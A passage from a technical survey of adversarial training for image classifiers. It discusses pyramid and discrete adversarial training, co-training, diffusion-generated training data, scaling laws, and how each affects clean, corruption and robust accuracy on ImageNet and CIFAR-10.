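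Fine-tuning can also start from an adversarially trained network. Zhu (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned only the layers that matter least for the network's robustness. This could improve both ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness, which contradicts an earlier claim that standard and robust classifiers need fundamentally different features.

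### Signs that larger encoders lose less

FARE reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet much less for the large encoder than for the small one. At 2/255, ViT-L/14 lost 0.7 points and ViT-B/32 lost 6.9. At 4/255, they lost 4.5 and 17.2 points, respectively. The numbers come from two papers and the encoders also differ in patch size, so the number of parameters may not fully explain the gap.

Khodabandeh and colleagues' results for DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels, fit the same pattern. They compared the small and base versions, which use the same patch size. When they doubled FARE's perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 14.1 percentage points for the small version and 8.9 for the base version. With LORE, the base version's clean accuracy was 80.2% at the smaller budget and 80.5% at the larger one.

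The ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 comparisons are better evidence that scale reduces the accuracy lost to adversarial training than the rising scores of robust models, because each has the original encoder as a baseline. But this evidence concerns clean accuracy. Testing whether the same holds for corruptions would require ImageNet-C scores for a large encoder before and after fine-tuning, and the direct comparison so far covers only the ViT-B/32.

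## Pyramid adversarial training for vision transformers

Adversarial images can also serve as data augmentation, without the aim of resisting attacks. In co-training, a network learns from both clean images and attacked versions of them. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, used a form of co-training that lowered a ViT-B's mCE from 52.5% to 45.0% and raised its clean accuracy. The trade-off they say the method breaks is between clean accuracy and accuracy on altered images. Later experiments suggest that networks trained this way have almost no robust accuracy, so the result does not remove the tradeoff between adversarial and corruption robustness.

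### Training on clean and attacked images together

Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it uses only attacked images. Co-training keeps the clean images and adds the attacked ones as a second term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in P}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+f(\theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image after ordinary augmentation, $P$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use, and $f(\theta)$ is a penalty on large weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the loss on attacked images counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives standard training.

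On ImageNet, this mixture usually gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) attributed this to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Attacked and clean images have different feature statistics, so statistics computed over both don't describe either group well. Their method, AdvProp, gives attacked images their own batch normalisation layers and shares all other weights. After training, they discard these extra layers and use the clean-image layers for every test image.

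They tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that range in size from B0 to B7. For B7, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2% and mCE fell from 59.4% to 52.9%. AdvProp lowered mCE more in larger networks, by 2.1 to 5.1 points in the five smallest and by 6.1 to 7.0 points in the three largest. Training on attacked images alone lowered clean accuracy, from 81.7% to 78.2% for B3.

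Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to split. Herrmann and colleagues therefore changed the attack and the regularisation instead.

### A perturbation at three scales

Making a per-pixel attack stronger eventually lowers clean accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues argue that an attacker who can make large changes to every pixel independently can destroy the object in the picture. A change in brightness can be much larger in ℓ2 length and still leave the object recognisable, because it moves many pixels together. Their pyramid attack combines small, flexible changes with large, structured ones:

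$$x^{a}=C_1\!\left(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}}m_s\,C_{\epsilon}(\delta_s)\right)$$

The perturbation $\delta_s$ has one value per colour channel for each square of $s$ by $s$ pixels. The function $C_\epsilon$ limits that value to between −6/255 and 6/255, and $m_s$ then multiplies it by 20, 10 or 1. The function $C_1$ keeps the pixels of the final image within their normal range. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the three levels are as follows.

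| Size of square (pixels) | Squares per image | Values the attacker can set | Multiplier | Largest change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 147 | 20 | 120/255 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 588 | 10 | 60/255 |
| 1 × 1 | 50,176 | 150,528 | 1 | 6/255 |

Suppose one 32-by-32-pixel square shows striped fur whose values in one colour channel alternate between 90 and 100. A per-pixel attack with a budget of 4/255 can raise every 90 to 94 and lower every 100 to 96. The stripes then differ by 2 instead of 10, so the pattern almost disappears. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.5.

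The coarsest level of the pyramid can add 100 to every value in the square, which gives 190 and 200. The ℓ2 length of this change is 12.5, or 25 times as large. The square looks much brighter, but the fur is still visible because the stripes are still 10 steps apart. Changes of this kind resemble uneven lighting or a patch of haze more than ordinary adversarial noise. The frequency analysis in the same paper also shows that the pyramid attack is concentrated in slow variations across the image.

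### Random labels and matched Dropout

An attack usually raises the loss on the correct label. A ViT trained with this kind of attack scored better on attacked images than on clean ones. This is called label leaking, and it happens because the perturbation depends on the correct label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. To avoid it, the attack instead pushes the network's prediction towards a randomly chosen label.

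The second change, matched Dropout, applies to Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Both reduce overfitting and are used here with a probability of 0.1. Most earlier work on adversarial training turned them off when creating and training on attacked images. In co-training, each clean image then updates only part of the network, while each attacked image updates all of it. The whole network also runs at test time, so the attacked images influence the final model more than the clean ones do, which lowers clean accuracy. Matched Dropout uses the same random choices for the clean image, the creation of the attack and the attacked image.

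### Results with and without extra data

The team trained ViT-B/16, a ViT-B with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with a strong augmentation recipe. The table gives results in per cent for three settings: training on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels, the same networks trained further on clean images at 384 pixels, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on clean ImageNet-1K images at 512 pixels. In the last setting, only pretraining used attacked images.

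| Training | Clean, 1K at 224 | mCE, 1K at 224 | Clean, 1K at 384 | mCE, 1K at 384 | Clean, 21K at 512 | mCE, 21K at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.92 | 52.46 | 81.44 | 58.19 | 84.42 | 46.69 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 52.49 | 81.42 | 57.31 | – | – |
| Co-training, pixel attack | 80.42 | 47.68 | 82.24 | 48.56 | 84.82 | 43.31 |
| Co-training, pyramid attack | 81.71 | 44.99 | 83.26 | 47.76 | 85.35 | 40.85 |

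Training with the pyramid attack raised corruption accuracy at 224 pixels from about 58% to 64%, by the earlier conversion from mCE. Higher clean accuracy accounts for only about one of those six points. The rest comes from the network keeping a larger share of its clean accuracy under corruption, about 78% instead of 72%.

The standard and co-trained networks here share all their other augmentations, unlike the ViT-B pair in ARES-Bench, so the attack is the likely cause of the gain. Random noise with the same pyramid structure did not improve mCE at 224 pixels, which shows that searching for a harmful perturbation matters. These results support Liu and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial examples are useful augmentation for a ViT, at least when the network also trains on clean images.

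Fine and coarse changes both contribute to the gain. Training with an attack on 16-by-16 squares alone lowered mCE by 2.2 points, and training with the pixel attack alone lowered it by 4.8. Combining the two lowered it by 7.2, roughly the sum. Adding the 32-by-32 level lowered it by only another 0.3 points, and a fourth level gave no further improvement.

Pretraining on more images reduced the benefit of the pyramid attack. The attack lowered mCE by 7.5 points at 224 pixels and 10.4 at 384, but by 5.8 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Its gain in clean accuracy fell from 1.8 points to 0.9. The 384-pixel result is the fairer comparison, because both those networks and the pretrained ones finished with clean training at a higher resolution. Moving from 224 to 384 pixels raised the standard network's mCE from 52.5 to 58.2, even though its clean accuracy improved. This may be because ImageNet-C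 images come at 224 pixels, and enlarging them makes them look less like the sharp images used in fine-tuning.

The change of resolution makes it hard to say exactly how much the benefits of extra data and adversarial augmentation overlap. The two methods seem to be partial substitutes, since both lower mCE but their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The pyramid attack still helped a network trained on 14 million images. The ViT-B co-trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels also has a lower mCE than the standard one pretrained on ImageNet-21K (45.0 against 46.7), although its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower.

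The paper's headline results are lower still, at 41.4% mCE without extra data and 36.8% with ImageNet-21K. The team chose the preprocessing, fine-tuning and Dropout settings that worked best on each test set, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The table's results use one common set-up and are safer for comparing training methods.

### When co-training hurts

The gain depends on details of the training recipe. Without Dropout on the attacked images, the network did worse on corruptions after pyramid training than after standard training. The next table adds accuracy on ImageNet-A (the set of hard photographs) and on sketches.

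| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean (%) | mCE (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.92 | 52.46 | 17.48 | 29.08 |
| Pixel attack, matched Dropout | 80.42 | 47.68 | 19.15 | 34.40 |
| Pixel attack, no Dropout on attacked images | 79.35 | 51.45 | 15.27 | 35.77 |
| Pyramid attack, matched Dropout | 81.71 | 44.99 | 22.99 | 36.77 |
| Pyramid attack, no Dropout on attacked images | 79.43 | 54.70 | 14.13 | 40.25 |

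The last row has the highest accuracy on sketches and the worst results on corruptions and ImageNet-A. Fully adversarially trained networks in ARES-Bench often showed a similar pattern, with gains on drawings and losses on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. This fits the team's explanation that, without Dropout, the attacked images dominate training. The effect is nearly 10 points of mCE, so a poor result from one recipe is weak evidence about adversarial examples in general.

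Small networks gained less. ViT-Ti/16 is a much smaller transformer, and the team trained it with two strengths of RandAugment.

| Training of ViT-Ti/16 | Clean, weak augmentation | mCE, weak augmentation | Clean, stronger augmentation | mCE, stronger augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.58 | 79.23 | 64.27 | 78.10 |
| Pixel attack | 64.66 | 74.54 | 62.78 | 77.67 |
| Pyramid attack | 65.49 | 74.30 | 65.61 | 74.72 |

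On the small network, the pyramid attack lowered mCE by 4.9 points with weak augmentation and 3.4 with stronger augmentation, compared with 7.5 on ViT-B. The pixel attack raised the small network's clean accuracy with weak augmentation and lowered it with stronger augmentation. A small network that already struggles to fit its training images has little capacity left for harder ones, so the best amount of augmentation depends on whether attacks are also used. ViT-B was trained with a different augmentation setting, so network size may not explain the whole difference, though the larger gain on the larger network agrees with AdvProp's results on EfficientNets.

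Pyramid training also helped other architectures. It improved the mCE of MLP-Mixer, a network that processes patches without attention or convolution, from 58.5 to 52.9 and raised its clean accuracy by a point. The pixel attack lowered MLP-Mixer's clean accuracy by 1.1 points and barely changed its mCE. With AdvProp's separate batch normalisation, pyramid training improved ResNet-50's mCE from 74.9 to 66.8. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* later tested pyramid training on ResNet-50 without the separate layers and found almost no gain on corruptions (76.4 against 76.7) and a loss of clean accuracy. Normalising clean and adversarial images separately still seems to matter for convolutional networks with batch normalisation.

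### Discrete adversarial training

Co-training limits the damage from attacked images by mixing in clean ones. Discrete adversarial training instead makes the attacked images look more natural. It uses VQGAN, a pretrained network that compresses an image into a grid of codes, each from a fixed list of 16,384, and rebuilds the image from them.

The method rebuilds the training image with VQGAN and computes which changes to the rebuilt image would raise the classifier's loss. It adds a single step in that direction to the original image and passes the result through VQGAN again. At the default strength, about 3.8% of the codes change. Because VQGAN can produce only combinations of its codes, the output contains less of the pixel noise that ordinary attacks add, and the attack can instead change something like a cat's eye colour. The classifier trains on these images, with no separate loss term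 for clean images.

On ViT-B/16, the gain in corruption accuracy mentioned earlier corresponds to a drop in mCE from 54.5 to 44.7, compared with 45.0 for pyramid training. Clean accuracy was slightly lower than with pyramid training (81.5% against 81.7%). In the same comparison on ViT-B/16, AdvProp reached an mCE of 51.5, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a version that needs less compute, reached 53.3. Both reduced clean accuracy.

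The best result came from ViT-H, a much larger transformer pretrained by masked autoencoding. Discrete adversarial fine-tuning lowered its mCE from 33.9 to 31.4 and barely changed its clean accuracy, which went from 86.9% to 87.0%. The 2.5-point gain is a quarter of the gain for ViT-B, and the relative reduction in mCE was also smaller, at 7% compared with 18%. As with ImageNet-21K, adversarial augmentation helped less when the starting network was strong. ViT-H and ViT-B differ in both size and pretraining, so this comparison cannot separate their effects on the gain.

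### One perturbation for the whole dataset

Pyramid training is expensive. The five-step attack needs five extra passes through the network, and training on both versions of every image doubles the batch, so the total is about seven times the cost of standard training. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, replaced the separate perturbation for each image with a single pattern for the entire dataset:

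$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The maximum is now taken outside the average, so the attacker must find one perturbation that is harmful across all the images. The training pass that updates the weights also gives the gradient for updating this universal pattern, so no extra passes are needed. On the team's hardware, a ViT-S/16 took 12.7 hours to train with the standard method, 88.9 hours with the five-step pyramid attack and 26.6 hours with the universal pattern.

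| Training of ViT-S/16 | Clean (%) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.84 | 42.18 | 12.7 |
| Universal pyramid, budget 8/255 | 80.28 | 41.02 | 26.6 |
| Universal pyramid, budget 12/255 | 80.04 | 40.37 | 26.6 |
| Pyramid, 1 step | 79.46 | 40.39 | 36.5 |
| Pyramid, 3 steps | 80.19 | 38.91 | 61.8 |
| Pyramid, 5 steps | 80.10 | 38.84 | 88.9 |

The paper labels the third column mCE, but the values look like plain error rates. This ViT-S has almost the same clean accuracy as the standard ViT-B of Herrmann and colleagues, whose mCE of 52.5 corresponds to an error rate of about 42%.

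The universal pattern improved clean accuracy slightly more than the five-step attack did, but its gain on corruptions was only a third of the five-step attack's at 8/255 and about half at 12/255. Perturbations fitted to each image therefore seem to help corruption accuracy but are not needed to improve clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues also found that the universal pattern caused far fewer errors than the five-step attack throughout training.

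The gains required both the pyramid and the clean images. A universal pattern without the coarse levels gave lower clean accuracy than standard training at every budget reported, and removing the clean images cut accuracy to 78.1%. The gains also depended on the other augmentation used. With only cropping and flipping, the universal method with a shrinking budget added 2.0 points of clean accuracy, but with RandAugment and Mixup the best gain was 0.4 points.

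### Robust accuracy after co-training

Herrmann and colleagues say that they are not concerned with adversarial robustness. The best evidence on how co-trained networks behave under attack comes from Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*. They trained ViT-B/16 networks on ImageNet-1K using one recipe with heavy augmentation, and varied how the networks used attacked images. The table gives their results in per cent. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at 4/255, and a dash marks a result the paper does not report.

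| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean | Corrupted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.64 | 64.45 | 0 |
| Co-training, pixel attack | 82.37 | – | 0 |
| Co-training, pyramid attack | 83.14 | 67.01 | – |
| Adversarial training | 76.88 | 55.44 | 56.19 |

Co-training with the pixel attack left the network with no robust accuracy, although it gave equal weight to clean and attacked images and trained on a two-step attack with the same perturbation budget as the test. A ResNet-50's robust accuracy also fell almost to zero by the end of training when clean and attacked images shared all the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues preserved robustness only by giving each kind of image a few parameters of its own, such as a separate input token in a ViT. This let one network switch between a standard and a robust mode, but its robust accuracy in the standard mode was still essentially zero.

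This comparison includes no robust accuracy figure for the pyramid-trained network, but it is probably also close to zero. The network uses the same weights for clean and attacked images, and its training attack aims at random labels, which is generally easier to resist than an attack free to cause any error. Its coarse perturbations are larger than 4/255, but resisting large, smooth changes differs from resisting small, irregular ones.

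The FGSM scores in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* are poor evidence of robustness. FGSM takes a single step, and against it the paper's ViT-B networks scored 44.3% with standard training, 50.4% with pyramid training, 51.8% with discrete adversarial training and 72.4% with AdvProp. A standard-trained network should score near zero under a strong attack. The paper also runs AutoAttack on the discretely trained networks and finds an improvement, but only at budgets of 1/255 and below. That gain shows somewhat better stability, but it does not establish robustness at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget.

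In the table from Rebuffi and colleagues, full adversarial training lowers corruption accuracy by 9.0 points. The standard network keeps 78% of its clean accuracy under corruption, while the adversarially trained one keeps 72%. If the latter had also kept 78%, its corruption accuracy would have been about 60%, so roughly half of the gap comes from lower clean accuracy and half from a larger proportional loss under corruption.

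This matched pair also settles much of the doubt about the ViT-B in ARES-Bench, where the adversarially trained version beat a weak standard baseline on corruptions. When the standard ViT-B is trained well enough to reach 82.6% clean accuracy, it does better on corruptions than the adversarially trained version, as is usual. *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023) also reports that transformers lose accuracy on altered images after adversarial training, although they still do better than robust convolutional networks.

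Budget size matters here too. The paper on discrete adversarial training lists the mCE of ResNet-50s that another group adversarially trained at several ℓ∞ budgets.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.13 | 76.70 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.73 | 76.86 |
| 1/255 | 72.05 | 78.34 |
| 2/255 | 69.10 | 80.09 |
| 4/255 | 63.86 | 85.14 |
| 8/255 | 54.53 | 91.59 |

Corruption error rises steadily with the perturbation budget. Only very small ℓ2 budgets reduced mCE below that of standard training, by at most 1.4 points. The benefit that Kireev and colleagues found at 1/255 on CIFAR-10 does not appear for this ResNet-50 on full ImageNet.

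Co-training therefore improves corruption accuracy without adding adversarial robustness, and robust training at 4/255 still lowers corruption accuracy. A pyramid-trained network has no known protection at that budget, so it belongs with the standard models in measurements of the corruption gap, which makes the gap larger. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained ViT-B of Rebuffi and colleagues is 9.0 points behind the standard network and 11.6 points behind the pyramid-trained one.

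## Diffusion-generated images as extra training data

Extra images can improve adversarial training, and a generative model, which learns to produce new images resembling its training set, can supply them in any quantity. On CIFAR-10, generated images have helped raise the clean accuracy of robust networks from about 85% to 96% and their accuracy under AutoAttack from 57% to 75%. This is strong evidence that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because it has too few training images. Robust networks have also improved on altered images by about as much as on clean ones, but few researchers have measured accuracy on corrupted images separately.

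### Robust overfitting

When adversarial training runs for long on a small dataset, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet (WRN-28-10), a ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of filters per layer. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 54.4% after 91 of 400 epochs but 45.3% at the end. By then, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images.

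The cause is still disputed, but the usual explanation is a shortage of images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A large network can memorise the right answer throughout a small box around each one without learning a rule that holds near other images, as in the staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues then added generated images without lengthening the training. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated. The table gives the results in per cent.

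| Generated images available | Clean, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.6 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 90.6 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 90.9 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 91.2 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Half a million generated images removed the overfitting. Adding more helped only slightly, which the team attributes to the network's limited capacity. Training length also sets a limit, because 400 epochs can use only 14 million generated images. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, the same architecture reached 67.3%.

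### How to make the extra images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out the method in three steps. They first trained an ordinary classifier and a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then sampled a million or more new images from the generator and let the classifier label them, since the generator did not provide labels. Finally, they adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of real and generated images:

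$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,f(x))\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the real training set, $\hat D$ is the distribution of generated images, and $f(x)$ is the pseudo-label that the ordinary classifier assigns to $x$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the real images, and $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary adversarial training.

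The best of their four generators was a diffusion model called DDPM. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

Images from a generator trained on the same 50,000 images help, even though the generator has no outside information. Gowal and colleagues argue that useful extra images should come from the same distribution as the training set without copying it. To test this, they found each new image's nearest neighbour among real training images, real test images and other new images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 90% of Mixup images but 29% of DDPM images. For DDPM images, it was a test image equally often, so the generator was filling in the space between training images.

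Generated images can improve robustness even when they are of poor quality. Blurry images sampled from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of each class raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 55.4%, while a million DDPM images raised it to 60.7%. Even with less accurate pseudo-labels, from a classifier that was 74% accurate instead of 96%, the network still reached 58.2%.

Gowal and colleagues also proved that generated images are as good as real ones for training a network of unlimited capacity, under three conditions. The pseudo-labels must be correct on realistic images, the generator must not produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of being generated. "Realistic" means drawn from the original distribution, so the result does not cover images degraded by fog or blur.

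With a million DDPM images, a WRN-70-16's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 57.1% to 63.6%, and with 100 million from a longer run it reached 66.1%. Two earlier networks of the same architecture, trained with extra real photographs, had similar robust accuracy (65.9% and 66.6%) but higher clean accuracy (91.1% and 92.2%, compared with 88.7%). Earlier that year, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had also proposed generated images as a source of variety that ordinary augmentation lacks.

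### Better generators

Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training pipeline but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their version of EDM takes the desired class as an input, so the images don't need pseudo-labels. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% under AutoAttack.

They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the features a pretrained network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. DDPM had an FID of 3.28 and EDM 1.82. When they degraded EDM's images by generating them in only five steps, the FID rose to 35.5 and a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. However, a better FID does not always mean higher robust accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, images from another generator, StyleGAN2,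 had a better FID than DDPM's (2.57 against 3.15) but gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy.

Stronger augmentation did not improve robust accuracy once the training set included a million generated images. Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment and RandAugment all gave between 62.8% and 63.3%, compared with 63.4% for cropping and flipping alone. The standard recipe for generated data therefore uses only cropping and flipping, which leaves out the changes in colour and contrast that tend to help on corrupted images. RandAugment lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so adding it back may be worthwhile if it improves corruption accuracy.

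### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, produced such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One of them has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

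where $L$ is the loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both $B$ and $E$ rise with the FID of the generated images, so poor images make extra data less useful and also raise the floor.

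The team fitted most of the formula's constants to 40 runs, which covered eight WideResNets and five dataset sizes. They fitted the effect of image quality to runs with three other sets of images. The formula then predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images not used in the fitting.

For a given amount of computation, the law gives the best combination of network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the computation should go to roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its training run. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With more computation, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, reached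 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack.

The laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the WRN-94-16 needed. Because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, Bartoldson and colleagues checked the limit in another way. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If people classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%. For 727 of the 2,629 images, the original label no longer seemed to fit the picture.

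These 727 images are about 7% of the test set. They weaken Raghunathan and colleagues' objection to theories in which a perturbation changes the correct answer, because this sometimes happens on 32-by-32-pixel images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The number is uncertain because it depends on classifications by three people from the team and GPT-4, a language model.

### Transformers overtake WideResNets

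Without extra data, transformers did poorly in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In the twenty-architecture comparison, the robust ViT was about 11 points less accurate than the robust WideResNet on clean images. Wu, Song and colleagues attributed this to overfitting in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, and trained ViTs with 50 million of Wang and colleagues' generated images. They used patches of only 2 by 2 pixels, indicated by the suffix "/2" in model names.

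ViT-B/2 gained far more from generated images than the WRN-28-10 did. Trained on real images alone, ViT-B/2 had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, it had 94.4% and 73.8%. In the main comparison, it reached 71.3% under AutoAttack, slightly more than the WRN-70-16, which has about three times as many parameters. The ViTs used a newer optimiser, Lion, but switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the optimiser does not explain the difference.

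The table shows the progress on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Source | Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result without extra data | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |
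| Wu and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.8 | 75.0 |

The ViT-L/2 has the highest robust accuracy in this line of work. Its lead is 3.9 points over the WideResNet that Wu and colleagues compare it with, which reaches 71.1%, but only 1.3 points over the stronger WRN-94-16. It was trained for 10,000 epochs. If each epoch had 50,000 images, as in Wang and colleagues' set-up, it processed 500 million images during training, the same number as the WRN-94-16.

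*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model while the classifier trains. It adds a loss that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those the diffusion model computes for the same image. This raised ViT-B/2 to 95.1% clean accuracy and 72.0% under AutoAttack, so results can improve by means other than adding more generated images.

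### Clean accuracy under shift

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models on data that differ from their training data. They focused on robust accuracy under such shifts but also measured accuracy on the shifted images without any attack. The next table gives these results for six networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Drop (points) |
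|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | none | 84.9 | 66.5 | 18.4 |
| WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| WRN-70-16, an earlier study | real photographs | 91.1 | 73.2 | 17.9 |
| WRN-70-16, *Fixing Data Augmentation* | real photographs | 92.2 | 74.8 | 17.4 |
| WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | 92.4 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.2 | 76.0 | 17.2 |

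From the top row to the bottom, clean accuracy rises by 8.3 points and shifted accuracy by 9.5, so the drop between them hardly changes. Whether the extra images are real or generated also makes little difference. The WRN-28-10 trained with generated images and the WRN-70-16 trained with real ones in *Fixing Data Augmentation* are nearly equal in both clean and shifted accuracy. Extra data seem to improve accuracy on shifted images mainly by improving accuracy in general.

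Errors on shifted images make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Between the first and last rows, the error rate on clean images falls by more than half, from 15.1% to 6.8%, while the rate on shifted images falls by only 28%, from 33.5% to 24.0%.

Only half of the shifted score comes from corruptions such as fog, noise and blur. Li and colleagues average results on the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions over their five severities, separately average results on four other test sets, and take the mean of the two averages. The OODRobustBench website lists the four sets as CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC and CIFAR-10-R. They contain ordinary photographs from other collections and, in CIFAR-10-R, renditions such as drawings.

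### Corruption accuracy on its own

The robust versions of the twenty CIFAR-10 architectures kept 89% to 91% of their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. If Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 and the TRADES network keep a similar share, their corruption accuracies are about 83% to 85% and 76% to 77%, respectively. By this estimate, the improvement on corruptions is seven or eight points, close to the improvement on clean images. The estimate assumes that much larger networks trained on generated images behave like the twenty, which none of these studies tested.

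Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) note in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that the effect of generated data on corruption robustness is little studied. They trained a WRN-28-4 without adversarial examples, using a million EDM images from Wang and colleagues, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training of WRN-28-4, without attacks | Clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
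|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 94.6 | 71.6 |
| The same, with 1 million generated images | 95.8 | 72.8 |
| AugMix | 95.8 | 86.6 |
| NoisyMix | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Best combination, including generated images, 600 epochs | 97.0 | 93.5 |

AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image, and NoisyMix adds noise and image mixing to AugMix. The best combination uses generated images, random transformations, erased patches, noise and style transfer, which gives an image the colours and textures of a painting. For most settings, the score is the best of three runs, which makes it slightly optimistic, but the differences between the rows are far larger than this could explain.

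The estimated 83% to 85% for the robust WRN-70-16 is well above the 71.6% of Siedel and colleagues' plain standard WRN-28-4, so the corruption gap would be negative with that baseline. This agrees with the RobustBench documentation, in which Croce and colleagues state that adversarial training helps on average on CIFAR-10-C. But the gap depends heavily on the baseline. The standard WideResNet in the twenty-architecture comparison scored 83.9%, which would leave almost no gap. With corruption-oriented augmentation, the WRN-28-4 is 8 to 10 points ahead of the robust model. This lead is not due to size, since the WRN-28-4 has only about 6 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the WRN-70-16.

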